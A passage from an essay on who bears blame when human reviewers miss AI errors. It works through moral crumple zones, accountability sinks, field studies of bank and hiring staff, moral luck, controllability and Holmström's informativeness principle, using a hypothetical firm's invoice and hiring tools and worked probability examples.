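Someone other than a reviewer can take the blame. Kroll and colleagues argue that common approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto front-line developers as well as users. If Calder blamed its data scientist for connecting the ranking tool to the job portal, after the data scientist had asked for a wider cut-off and been refused, the data scientist would be a crumple zone too.

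The term is easy to overuse. Calling someone a crumple zone means claiming that other people had more control and received less blame, which requires evidence of what the person could see, what they could change and how long they had. An employee who ignores a clear warning is not a crumple zone just because a computer was involved.

### Gaps, scapegoats and sinks

Several neighbouring ideas describe other ways in which responsibility goes astray, and people often confuse them with Elish's.

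Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in a 2004 article. He argued that when a machine changes its behaviour through learning, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do, and that it is then unfair to hold them responsible. Suppose Calder's invoice tool keeps learning from the accountants' corrections. After a year it has started approving one supplier's bills without comparing them with earlier ones, and it pays the same bill twice. The vendor tested the tool properly, Calder monitored it as the vendor advised, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the change. On Matthias's view, nobody can fairly be blamed, so if Calder reprimands the accountant who was on duty that day, it is using that accountant as a crumple zone.

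But a crumple zone can form even when there is no responsibility gap. After the Uber crash, there were specific decisions to examine, such as switching off the Volvo's safety features. Blaming the driver drew attention away from the people who had made those decisions.

Elish considers a crumple zone to be more than a scapegoat because the way people have set up the system steers blame towards the operator, whatever anyone intends. If Calder's financial controller mistakenly sets the invoice tool's error limit at 20% instead of 2%, and then tells the board that the accountants were careless, she is making scapegoats of them. But suppose an outside investigator with no wish to protect anyone finds that the ranking tool met its specification and sees the HR officer's name beside "check rejections" in a list of duties. He may honestly conclude that her check failed, so she still takes the blame.

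For doctors, the problem is mainly legal and financial. In 2024 a group of British clinicians, lawyers and safety researchers led by Tom Lawton warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. If a doctor follows an AI tool's recommended dose and the dose harms the patient, the patient may think the tool was at fault and sympathise with the doctor, but sue the doctor anyway because the doctor made the final decision. The doctor then carries the liability without much of the blame. An HR officer is more likely to be blamed than held liable. Her employer will normally pay for her mistakes at work, but she can still get a reprimand or lose her colleagues' trust. Elish's paper is about this kind of blame rather than legal liability, although she expects public perceptions of fault to influence the law.

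In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes accountability sinks. An organisation creates one when it hands a decision to a rule or system and the people affected cannot reach anyone able to change it. If Calder sent rejections from an address that accepts no replies, and took the HR officer's number off its website, it would create an accountability sink, and no one would take the blame because the planner's complaint would go unheard.

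*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) uses a similar term, "ethics sinks", for structures in which responsibility dissipates when public bodies use AI. Schmitz and Bryson argue that these sinks come from how people design the organisation and that AI does not make them inevitable. How people describe a tool may also matter. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers in which presenting an AI system as an employee reduced the accountability that managers placed on individuals by nine percentage points and raised the AI's share by eight.

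A crumple zone, which concentrates blame on one person, can occur in the same situation as an accountability sink, which lets everybody escape blame. For example, a bank's software may reject a loan application when the loan officer has no power to overrule it. The customer cannot reach anyone who can change the decision, and the loan officer is the only person available to be angry with.

### Explaining refusals that someone else decided

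Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed bank staff in this position for *From Tool to Agent*. All 16 participants worked in the United States. Six were doctors, five were bankers and loan officers, and five belonged to a mixed group that the researchers label "management": two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half and included a demonstration of the AI system. The researchers then compared the workplaces by who made the important decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it went wrong.

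They found AI in three roles. In the hospitals and clinics it was an *assistant*. It might flag a possible bleed on a scan, but the doctor made the decision and was responsible for it. Doctors wanted to know when the tool was likely to be unreliable and what alternatives it had considered. Experts preferred short signals they could check quickly, while trainees needed longer reasons they could learn from. The tools gave everyone the same information.

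In the banks, AI was an *arbiter*. An automated underwriting system approved or refused a loan, and the employee passed the result to the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Lee and colleagues call such employees explainers-of-record. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations who both applied. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only say he was sorry. Two branch managers recalled customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance. The managers thought the refusals didn't account for this context, but the system gave them little opportunity to add it.

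The bank staff wanted explanations mainly so they would have something to tell the customer, such as which factors had led to the refusal and what the customer could change before applying again.

AI took the role of *manager* where its output became the default and staff had to justify doing anything else, as happened with shift schedules and hiring. The recruiting director said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation unless someone had a very strong reason not to, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team. His team formally makes its own decisions, much as Calder's HR officer can reinstate rejected candidates. If her colleagues want a reason every time she reinstates someone, but not when she lets a rejection stand, she will probably reinstate fewer people.

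Not everyone in this group thought staff should have more freedom to depart from the system. The supply chain analyst complained that employees who ignored its output disrupted everyone else's work. A crew member wanted to know why one colleague always seemed to get the same station, but had no way to find out how the system assigned stations. Explaining a single day's schedule would not have answered that question, because it was about a pattern.

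Lee and colleagues use the phrase "accountability-authority asymmetry" for arrangements in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has shifted partly or fully to the AI. They saw it most clearly in the banks. This asymmetry is a version of the mismatch between accountability and control that Grote and colleagues warned about.

An underwriting system can refuse a loan only because someone at the bank bought it, approved the lending criteria and decided that branch staff could not overrule it. Saying that the AI has the authority leaves those people out, which is the effect that worried Elish. Lee and colleagues note that the employee who uses a system may not be the one who chose how much autonomy it has, but they did not interview anyone who made those choices, or any customers or system designers.

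The study also drew each role almost entirely from one kind of workplace, so the researchers cannot tell whether the loan officers' difficulties came from the AI's role or from something about banking. They present the three roles as a way to analyse what they saw and do not claim that the list is complete. Because the paper describes awkward conversations with customers rather than disciplinary hearings, it is good evidence that some staff have to answer for decisions they did not make, but weaker evidence that their employers punish them for it.

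Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied the same predicament over several years in *‘Let Me Explain’*. Each had been doing fieldwork at a different company, and they noticed that at each one senior management had given an AI tool decisions that experts used to make. The experts could not easily overrule the tool, but they still had to present its decisions to the people they served, whom the researchers call clients.

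| Company | Experts and their clients | What the AI decided | Fieldwork | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bank, about 135,000 employees | Loan consultants and customers | Whether to approve a loan | 2019–2025 | 70 |
| Plant-breeding company, about 3,000 employees | Seed sorters and supply chain managers | Which seeds to select | 2021–2023 | 23 |
| Consumer goods firm, over 200,000 employees | Recruiters and senior managers | Which candidates to select | 2018–2022 | 46 |

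The figures for the bank and the consumer goods firm include informal conversations. The researchers also watched the experts at work, so their evidence depends less on what people chose to say about themselves.

Mayer and colleagues found that experts tried to rebuild their authority by explaining the AI's decisions, and that some succeeded. They distinguish four ways of doing this: masking, showcasing, enhancing and calibrating. The outcome depended on whether clients regarded the experts' knowledge as unique, and whether the experts met them often enough to learn what they needed. Clients understood the decisions better and were more willing to accept them when experts adapted their explanations to those needs. Otherwise, clients could neither understand nor endorse the decisions, and the experts lost standing.

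So an explainer-of-record is not always helpless. But Mayer and colleagues studied whether clients accepted a decision, and a client can accept a bad decision. The German bank gave its loan consultants a one-page set of rules that only approximated why the AI had refused a loan. A consultant who presents those rules skilfully protects her own reputation, but she also prevents complaints that might have revealed a fault in the system. If she presents them badly, the client may well blame her.

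### Testing AI assistants in Finland

Marta Choroszewicz, a senior researcher at the University of Eastern Finland, argues that users of software that drafts text or answers questions become moral crumple zones, even though such software seems to leave them much more control. Someone who asks Microsoft's Copilot for a letter, for example, can rewrite every line before sending it. Choroszewicz spent two and a half years doing ethnographic fieldwork on AI projects in two Finnish organisations and examined three cases of generative AI tools for administrative and frontline work in the public sector.

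Choroszewicz identifies five mechanisms that put users in this position. One is an assumption that a human will oversee the tool and bear the liability. Another is that the tools were immature, although their promoters marketed them as "sparring buddies". Users also had to learn by trial and error what the tools could do, and could find out little about how developers had built them. Finally, the tools made persuasive mistakes, so users had to stay vigilant.

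A pilot becomes a crumple zone after a crash, but the Finnish staff took on their burden in advance, whether or not anything later went wrong. Applying the term to them stretches Elish's definition, which is about misattributing blame for a failure, but it helps explain why the blame falls on staff. Once an organisation has told staff that checking is their job, any error that gets through is treated as a checking error. And when a user quietly corrects a bad draft, the correction may never count against the tool. Choroszewicz says that the users' role tends to shield the tools from wider scrutiny.

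She also co-wrote a related study that followed a tool built on a language model for nearly a year and a half. The tool was meant to help claims specialists find their way through complex and scattered material. The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration even when AI tools fail* is about how such projects survive when the tools underperform, and it points to optimism and political pressure to adopt the latest technology as forces behind them. If managers keep a weak tool in use for reasons like these, the people who work with it have to make up for its shortcomings.

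Two organisations in one country are too few to show how common this is, but researchers elsewhere have similar worries. Paul Michael Garrett applies Elish's concept to British social workers who use assistants such as Copilot and Magic Notes. He questions the industry's assurance that the "human in the loop" has the ethical capacity to override AI.

### "Human error" at Microsoft and Starbucks Korea

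In 2023 Microsoft's MSN website published a travel guide to Ottawa that recommended visiting the city's food bank "on an empty stomach". After commentators mocked the article, Microsoft took it down and attributed the problem to human error. Truthout's *Blaming Workers for AI Shortcomings* quotes the company's statement, which also said that a combination of algorithmic techniques and human review had produced the content, "not a large language model or AI system".

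Truthout's opinion piece treats this as a moral crumple zone. It doubts Microsoft's denial, citing only the company's earlier trouble with chatbots, and suggests that it doesn't really matter whether human error was to blame. It does matter, because Elish's concept is about misattributed responsibility. If the reviewer had plenty of time, read the line about the empty stomach and approved it anyway, "human error" fairly described at least part of what happened.

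According to Microsoft, software generated the text and a person let it through. The reviewer had an easier task than Calder's HR officer because the mistake was visible on the page and took no specialist knowledge to spot. But the quoted words don't show how many articles the reviewer had to check in an hour or whether they could hold one back. They also don't name the reviewer, so no individual publicly took the blame. The phrase "human error" did turn attention from how Microsoft was producing articles to one person's lapse. That shift fits Elish's description, but we cannot tell whether it was unfair without knowing the reviewer's workload and whether they could stop an article.

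Starbucks Korea's staff had more obvious control. In May 2026 the company promoted a range of tumblers, including one called the Tank, and named 18 May "Tank Day". On that date in 1980 the South Korean army sent tanks and paratroopers into the city of Gwangju to crush a pro-democracy uprising, and killed hundreds of civilians. The slogan, about slapping a tumbler down on a desk, made things worse because in 1987 police had tortured a student activist to death and claimed that he dropped dead after an officer slapped a desk.

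Engelland (2026) retells the company's explanation in *What a coffee tumbler tells us about responsibility in the AI era*. A team in a hurry asked an AI tool for slogans and used one of its suggestions. The campaign then went through four stages of approval and seven sign-offs, but several of the people who signed had not opened the attached file. The company skipped the legal review to save time. Within about a week, it had removed members of the team, and the head of Starbucks Korea was no longer in the job.

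These employees do not fit Elish's description well. They could read the slogan, they knew the date and they could have refused to sign. According to Engelland, neither historical reference would be obscure to a Korean reader. By the company's account, the AI only supplied the slogan. The blame also reached the head of the company, whereas in a crumple zone it would have stopped with someone lower down.

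Engelland still thinks the company was wrong to focus on individuals. People sign without reading when their managers have let it become normal, and firing those who signed doesn't change that. This is a good reason to blame senior managers as well, but it doesn't excuse someone who approved a file without opening it. Engelland is more persuasive about what happened next. Starbucks Korea closed its stores early and put some 24,000 employees through history and cultural-sensitivity training, including baristas, who were closest to the customers but had no control over the campaign. Training is not the same as blame, but Engelland says the public saw it as misdirection.

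Engelland, who writes for the research arm of Thomson Reuters, also cites a company survey in which 47% of respondents placed final responsibility for an AI-assisted error on the individual professional. That view is reasonable when a manager approves a campaign without reading it, but much harder to defend when a loan officer has to tell a customer about a refusal that the officer can neither explain nor change.

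## The argument that blaming reviewers is unfair

Suppose that after the planner complains, Calder's HR director puts a written warning on the HR officer's file for missing a good candidate. The application was never in the officer's sample, so most people would probably call the warning unfair. Their reasoning might go like this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they could have known of the fault and prevented it at a cost that others could reasonably ask them to bear.
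2. Many reviewers of AI outputs lack the knowledge, time or authority to do this.
3. So it is unfair to hold those reviewers responsible for the errors that get through.

Premise 2 is a factual claim that researchers can test by measuring how reviewers perform. Premise 1 is a claim about fairness, and philosophers, managers and economists, among others, have reasons to reject it.

The conclusion follows only if "responsible" has the same meaning throughout. Premise 1 is plausible for moral blame and punishment but false for liability, since Calder may have to pay compensation for a rejection that nobody there could have foreseen. It is also false for accountability, because the HR director has to explain a rejection that happened before she arrived. The argument can establish at most that some reviewers don't deserve blame or punishment for some errors, and Calder could still ask those reviewers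 what happened.

### Knowledge, control and cost

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes two conditions that philosophers usually place on blame. The person must have had enough control over what they did, and must have been aware of the relevant facts, such as what they were doing and what might come of it. The vendor's engineer controlled her change to the parser, but she didn't know Calder's settings, which excuses her.

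Ignorance excuses less when it is the person's own fault. In the entry's example, John mistakes a button on a wall for a light switch, presses it and starts a treadmill with Mary standing on it, and she breaks an arm. If he had earlier thrown away the operating booklet unread, that would be what the philosopher Holly Smith calls a benighting act, one that leaves a person ignorant later. A Calder accountant does something similar if she skips an hour's paid training on duplicate bills and then approves a duplicate.

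Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is someone's own fault. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that it is only if it results from something the person did while fully aware that it was wrong. On this view, the accountant who skipped the training because she thought it was optional would be blameless, and so would a great many people we ordinarily blame. Most philosophers reject that result. One group, the capacitarians, thinks a person is at fault for not knowing something if they should and could have known it, given the available evidence, a fair opportunity to take it in, and their mental abilities.

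Premise 1 uses the capacitarian standard, which is harder on reviewers because it allows blame for honest oversights. In George Sher's example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, which normally takes a few minutes. A dispute at the school keeps her for hours, she forgets the dog, and she comes back to find it unconscious. She meant no harm and never decided to take a risk, but many people would still blame her. An accountant who overlooks a wrong bank account number on her 240th invoice of the day has made a similar mistake.

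Whether the accountant could have noticed the error depends on what "could" means. For Sher, it means that she would have noticed it in a suitable range of similar situations. By that test, an accountant who catches seven out of ten wrong invoices could probably have caught most of the ones she missed. So claiming that a reviewer could not have caught a particular error is often a bad defence. A better defence is that she could not have caught every error without far more time than she had.

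This is why premise 1 mentions cost. The accountant could compare every invoice with the original order and call each supplier, but she would have to work unpaid evenings or let invoices pile up until her manager complained. William FitzPatrick, another philosopher in this debate, asks what we could reasonably expect of a person given their abilities and the opportunities their social setting provides. At work, the employer provides most of those opportunities. It would be unfair for Calder to set a pace that leaves the accountant no time to call suppliers and then blame her for not calling them.

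The accountant can often tell someone, at little risk to herself, that she can't check properly. If she knows she can't and signs "checked" anyway, she may be at fault for the signature even if she is not at fault for the error. If she has told the financial controller, who replied that the pace would stay as it was, the controller bears most of that fault. If the last person to complain lost their job, speaking up was risky, and she has more of an excuse.

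### The same fault with different results

Two Calder accountants each approve ten invoices without opening them. One batch has no errors, but the other includes a duplicate of a $30,000 bill, so the company pays that bill twice. Calder disciplines the accountant who approved the duplicate and never learns that her colleague hadn't opened the invoices either.

Philosophers call this a case of moral luck. *Moral Luck* (Nagel, 1979) describes a truck driver who kills a child because he neglected to have his brakes checked. The driver will blame himself for the death. If no child had run into the road, he would have blamed himself only slightly, for neglecting the brakes. He controlled his negligence but not whether a child ran into the road. Nagel observes that blame in such cases seems to correspond to the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. He finds this pattern absurd if responsibility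 depends on control, but thinks we can't easily give it up.

Moral luck is a problem for premise 1 because people already blame each other for things partly outside their control. Nagel adds that if we consistently required control, almost nobody would be responsible for anything, since nobody chooses their temperament or the situations they face. If reviewers were excused because they lacked full control, the financial controller and the vendor's engineer would be excused too.

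Premise 1, however, requires only that the person could have known of the fault and prevented it with reasonable effort, not that she had full control. Nagel himself counts ignorance of the circumstances as an ordinary excuse. He also multiplies the loss by the fault, so bad luck can make a careless accountant's position worse. It can't make a reviewer who did her work properly blameworthy, because she has no fault to multiply. In his example, a driver who is entirely without fault feels terrible about the death but has no reason to reproach himself.

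Many philosophers deny that luck affects how much a person is to blame, even when that person was careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes Zimmerman's distinction between how many things a person is responsible for and how blameworthy they are. Under this distinction, the accountant who paid the duplicate is responsible for more than her colleague, because her approval cost the company $30,000, but she is no more to blame.

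The same entry describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery. Participants who compared two scenarios that differed only in outcome tended to blame both people equally. Participants who saw only one scenario assigned more blame when the outcome was harmful, almost entirely because they assumed the person had been more negligent. A manager investigating a double payment also sees only one scenario. Calder's controller could correct for this by pulling the other accountants' files from the same afternoon.

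### How accountants judge managers

Premise 1 is much like the controllability principle in management accounting. *High Uncontrollability* (Caglio and Ditillo, 2023) describes it as the principle that managers answer only for what happens under their direct control. If the price of brass rises, Calder should not count the extra cost against the head of its factory. By the same reasoning, it should not count the tool's error rate against the accountants who check the tool's work.

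The evidence that managers work better when they are judged only on what they can control (the controllability principle) is mixed. *Application of the controllability principle and managerial performance* analyses a survey of 440 managers. Applying the principle affected their performance only by changing how clear their duties seemed and how much the demands on them seemed to conflict. The effect was not significant among top-level managers, apparently because they coped better with things they couldn't control. An accountant who reviews invoices has less power than any of these managers, so she may need the principle even more, but the survey did not cover people like her.

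Applying the controllability principle strictly also has drawbacks. *What Is This Thing Called Controllability?* (Chua, Graaf and Kraus, 2026) follows a Swedish municipality's redesign of its performance measurement system. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *What is controllability in municipality governance?*, strict use of the principle could get in the way of broader goals, such as talking with citizens or dealing with problems that cross departments, while looser use could frustrate professionals who felt accountable for things outside their control.

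*The (Un)Controllability Principle* (Zureich, 2023) argues that people can benefit from being accountable for what they don't control. Employees who focus on their goals tend to ignore information that seems irrelevant to them. If their pay depends partly on their colleagues' performance, they start to notice that performance and learn from it. In Zureich's experiment, participants made better decisions when their pay depended on factors they couldn't control, even though this gave them a weaker financial incentive. The effect was stronger when those factors were more informative.

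Calder could use this finding. If part of the accountants' bonus depended on how many errors the invoice tool made, they might learn which suppliers' bills it tends to misread. But they would learn this only if Calder told them about errors it discovered later. The experiment was also about pay, so it doesn't support giving an accountant a written warning because the tool made many errors in a month. Grote and colleagues also cite a review in which feeling accountable reduced biases in people's decisions only when they understood those biases.

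Even a company that accepts the principle has to decide what a reviewer controls, and the people involved may disagree. *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments* (Gay, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments on how bosses and their staff differ on this. If the controller alone decides whether the accountants could have caught an error, she has a stake in the answer, because she also set their workload.

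### Accepting the duty and gaining from the tool

A manager might reply that reviewers accept these duties with the job. Auditors and surgeons know that their mistakes can be serious, and employers pay them partly for taking on that responsibility. An accountant who agrees to check invoices can't complain when the company holds her to that agreement.

Agreement does change what we can expect of someone. A qualified accountant has promised to know things that a passer-by need not, such as what a duplicate bill looks like. If she falls short of what she agreed to do, she is at fault even if she never thought about it. But she agreed to check invoices with reasonable care in the time she had, not to catch every error. An employer could write that stricter promise into her contract, but it would not make her better at spotting errors.

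Real consent also requires that Calder's HR officer knew what the duty involved and had some freedom to refuse it. Calder hired her to interview people and deal with contracts. When it introduced the ranking tool, her manager added "check rejections" to her job description. She could have refused, but perhaps only by looking for another job. Her consent counts for much less than that of someone who applied for a reviewing job, knew how often the tool failed and negotiated a salary to match.

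It also seems fair that people who benefit from a tool should bear some of its risks. The tool has taken over the dullest part of the job for Calder's accountants, who used to type account codes all day, so perhaps they should accept some of the consequences when it goes wrong.

How much of the cost of errors reviewers should bear depends on how much they gain from the tool. At Calder, the accountants still work eight hours for the same pay, and most of the savings go to the company, which needs fewer of them. If Calder gave them a share of the savings, it could reasonably reduce that share in a month with many errors. That would only divide a cost, whereas a reprimand would accuse the accountants of wrongdoing, and benefiting from a tool is no evidence of that. Nagel similarly says that strict liability, which applies without fault, may be useful in law but is irrational as a moral position.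 The law often limits how much of a loss an employer can pass on to an employee.

### Taking responsibility and owing an explanation

People sometimes take responsibility for harm that wasn't their fault, and we admire them for it. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel, and he may want to do something for the family. We would think less of him if he felt nothing. Susan Wolf describes a virtue, which she says has no name, of taking responsibility for the consequences of our actions even when we aren't to blame for them. She compares it to generosity because it means giving more than justice requires.

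Wolf's virtue shows that a person can reasonably respond to an outcome they didn't control. It would be decent of the HR officer to telephone the planner, apologise and offer to put her forward for the next vacancy. But that doesn't entitle Calder to discipline the officer for not calling. Generosity is by definition more than justice demands, and an employer that punishes people for not showing it is demanding it anyway. It would be worse still if Calder treated the officer's apology as an admission of fault, since officers would soon learn not to apologise.

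Some philosophers think we can expect, or even demand, a response like this from a person who caused harm without fault. Others object that if such a person is right to blame themselves more when the harm is greater, we have less reason to deny that they really are more to blame. But apologizing or offering help is different from blaming oneself. The HR officer can be sorry that the planner lost her chance without believing that she herself did anything wrong.

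The planner has a stronger claim than Calder. She lost a chance at a job, and she is entitled to an answer from someone. It would be bad if the HR officer, the engineer and the data scientist each had a good excuse and nobody spoke to her. Lechterman calls the lack of ways to appeal against harmful algorithmic decisions a glaring injustice.

This is a good reason for Calder to name someone who must answer to applicants, but it doesn't determine who that should be. The HR officer can say only what she saw, while the HR director can find out about the cut-off, the parser and the ignored warning, and can offer the planner an interview. If the company makes the HR officer answer the planner because she is the easiest person to reach, the planner will get sympathy but learn very little.

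Lechterman separates two kinds of accountability. In the first, someone who delegates work can ask for a report on how it went, even if nobody has done anything wrong. In the second, people look for the cause of a harm, judge whether someone did wrong and may impose a penalty. Calder is entitled to the report in either case. It can ask the HR officer how many rejections she checked that week, what her screen showed and whether anything looked odd. She can answer in ten minutes, and her answers may help the company find the fault in the parser.

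So premise 1 is too strict a test of whether a reviewer must explain an error. She can owe an explanation even when she could not have prevented the error, but only for her own part of the process. Questions about how the model ranked the planner should go to the vendor. Calder should also keep the explanation separate from the decision about discipline. If every explanation goes straight onto a personnel file, a reviewer who notices her own mistake has a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

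### Economists on judging by results

Economists have a more technical objection to premise 1. Calder usually can't watch how carefully an accountant checks each invoice. It sees only the results, such as whether a wrong invoice got through. If the results are evidence of her effort, Calder has a reason to use them even though she doesn't fully control them. Ignoring them might reward people who don't try.

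The economist Bengt Holmström made this idea precise in the informativeness principle. His paper *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) studied contracts between someone who delegates work and a worker whose effort they can't observe. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), states that an extra piece of information is worth using in a contract if and only if it reveals something about what the worker did that the other information doesn't. Even a very noisy measure can pass this test. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018), economists believe the principle is the most robust result in research on such contracts.

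The mathematics in the lecture uses a worker who can make either a high or a low effort. Write *f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) for the probability of a result *x* when effort is high and *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*) for its probability when effort is low. The best pay *s*(*x*) for encouraging high effort then satisfies

1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ[1 − *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*)/*f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)].

Here *u*′ is how much the worker values one more dollar, and λ and μ are positive constants. The left side rises with pay, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. If the result is equally likely under high and low effort, the bracket is zero and the worker gets a flat wage. Pay rises above that wage when the result is more likely under high effort and falls below it when the result is less likely. The further the ratio is from one, the larger the adjustment.

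Holmström therefore reinterprets the controllability principle to mean that employers should base pay on the most informative measure they have, which can include things a worker doesn't control if these help to filter out luck. Two Calder accountants who check bills from the same tool face the same stream of errors. If both miss more errors in March, the tool has probably got worse, but if only one does, her work deserves a closer look. Neither controls the other's results, but comparing them makes the judgement of each fairer. Holmström also warns that comparing people who work together can discourage them from helping each other.

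Holmström's example of home insurance supports the critics of outcome-based blame. If a householder can make a break-in less likely by locking the doors, but the locks don't affect how much a burglar takes, the insurer should charge the householder a fixed amount for any break-in and cover the rest. The insurer learns nothing more about whether the doors were locked from the size of the loss. Similarly, a missed duplicate bill for $30,000 at Calder is often no more evidence of carelessness than one for $300. But the amount is relevant if the company told its accountants to spend more time on large invoices.

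The principle is also about incentives. The lecture points out that in the model, oddly, the worker's pay falls after a bad result even though the result tells the employer nothing new about the worker's effort. Once the contract is in place, the employer already knows that the worker is making a high effort, because the contract gives them reason to. Pay still falls because, without that prospect, the worker would have had less reason to try. This can be fair as an agreed pay scheme. The model assumes that the worker is free to turn the contract down, so the employer has to offer enough to make up for the risk. A written warning, however, is a judgment that the accountant did something wrong, and nobody can justify that judgment by saying that the threat of a warning made her careful.

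But in practice, managers do use results to find out who was careless. Even if an accountant's pay never changes, Calder may say that missing an error is evidence that the accountant was careless. Whether it is good evidence depends on how often careful people miss such errors.

### One accountant and 300 invoices

The numbers in this example are invented. An accountant reviews 300 invoices in an eight-hour day, which gives her 96 seconds for each. Six of the invoices (2%) are wrong. A careful accountant catches 70% of wrong invoices and a careless one catches 40%. For both, catching one error doesn't affect the chance of catching the next.

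A careful accountant catches all six with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12%. So the chance that at least one error gets past her is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

For a careless accountant the chance is 1 − 0.4⁶, or about 99.6%.

Suppose the controller doesn't know which kind of accountant she employs and thinks that the two are equally likely. An auditor rechecks the day's work and tells her that something got through. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the accountant is careless is now

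0.996 / (0.996 + 0.882) ≈ 53%.

Before the audit it was 50%. The error carried information, as Holmström's principle requires, but very little. If Calder reprimanded an accountant every time an error got through, it would reprimand a careful accountant on 88% of her working days.

The result depends on how the error is discovered. Suppose the auditor picks one wrong invoice, checks whether the accountant stopped it, and finds that they didn't. A careless accountant is twice as likely as a careful one to have let it through (60% against 30%), so the probability of carelessness rises to about 67%. If a supplier's complaint reveals the error, the probability is somewhere between the figures for these two cases, and close to 67% if few missed errors are ever discovered. But even at 67%, the chance of punishing a careful person is one in three, which is still high. If only one accountant in ten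 is careless, learning that the accountant missed the invoice the auditor picked raises the probability of carelessness to just 18%.

The kind of error also matters, because missing an obvious one is stronger evidence of carelessness. Suppose a careful accountant would miss a bill from a supplier called "TEST SUPPLIER DO NOT PAY" once in 1,000 times, and a careless one would miss it once in 20. If the odds that an accountant is careless start out even, a single miss raises them to 50 to 1, which gives the controller good reason to question how the accountant checks bills. This is probably why people have so little sympathy for someone who approves a campaign without opening the file.

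The workload causes much of the problem, and the accountant doesn't set it. To have even a 50% chance of a day without a miss, she would need to catch 89% of the wrong invoices. If she could do that with three minutes per invoice, the financial controller's decision to allow 96 seconds explains most of the errors that get through. By Holmström's principle, those errors are then useful evidence for judging the controller.

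### Better evidence of care

Calder could learn much more by planting errors. On each of 20 working days, someone outside the team would add one false invoice to the accountant's pile and block the payment if she approved it. Calder would know how many planted errors there were, which it never knows for real errors. The table compares this test with the other kinds of evidence, using the same catch rates and again starting from even odds.

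| What the controller learns | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Probability of carelessness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one error got through today | 88% | 99.6% | 53% |
| One particular wrong invoice got through | 30% | 60% | 67% |
| No errors got through today | 12% | 0.4% | 3% |
| She caught 8 of 20 planted errors | 0.4% | 18% | 98% |
| She caught 14 of 20 planted errors | 19% | 0.5% | 2% |

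A day without any misses is far better evidence about an accountant than a day with one. Calder would therefore have more reason to reward her for a clean day than to punish her for an error, but it would only know the day was clean if a second person rechecked all 300 invoices.

Even with 20 planted errors, about one careful accountant in nine would catch 11 or fewer, the point at which the evidence begins to favour carelessness. With 60 planted errors over three months, about one careful accountant in 100 would get a result that favours carelessness. Calder could also recheck a random sample of approved invoices, but errors among these are rare. In 1,000 of them, it would expect to find about six errors if the accountant was careful and 12 if the accountant was careless.

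The tests should resemble the errors the tool makes, and accountants should know the company runs them. Calder must also count false alarms, since someone who rejects every invoice will catch every planted error. Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that measured its branch managers daily on how many products they sold. Some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge.

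His work on jobs with several tasks suggests another approach. It is easy to count how many invoices an accountant checks in an hour and hard to measure how well she checks them. If Calder rewards speed, she will take time away from accuracy. The company could try to reward accuracy directly, but the noisier the measure, the weaker the reward should be. In Holmström's simplest model, the best share of measured output to pay as a bonus is

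α = 1/(1 + *rσ*²*c*″),

where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of noise in the measure and *c*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If *r* and *c*″ are both 1, raising σ² from 1 to 9 cuts the bonus share from a half to a tenth. When accuracy is very hard to measure, it may work better to drop the speed target and pay a fixed salary. This would also give the accountant more of the time that premise 1 says she needs.

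If she still catches far fewer planted errors than colleagues with the same screen, training and workload, Calder can fairly criticise her, because their results show what a person can do with reasonable effort. But this comparison is useful only if care makes a large difference to how many errors a person catches. Suppose a careful accountant would catch 10% of the tool's errors and a careless one 5%. There would then be only about a 58% chance that someone who caught just one of 20 planted errors was careless. A month of testing would show that the check works poorly, but it would reveal little about her.

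## Whether reviewers can catch an AI system's errors

The catch rates for Calder's accountants were made up, but researchers have measured how well real recruiters, lenders and other office workers check an AI system's advice. Their results test the argument's second premise, that many reviewers lack what they need to catch the system's errors. A reviewer may lack knowledge, time or authority, and someone who has all of these can still stop paying attention.

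Much of this research is about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person acts on flawed advice, as when an accountant approves the account code the tool suggests although the invoice description contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system missed something, as when the accountant overlooks a duplicate bill that the tool did not flag. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act mentions the bias by name. People can also trust a tool too little and introduce errors by overruling good advice.

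### Recruiters with a biased adviser

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested 528 people in the United States on a task much like the HR officer's. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Four of the CVs were equally good, two from white men and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth, from someone in a different line of work, was included to check that participants were paying attention. Each participant did this four times, once alone and three times with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers made these recommendations neutral, moderately biased or completely biased.

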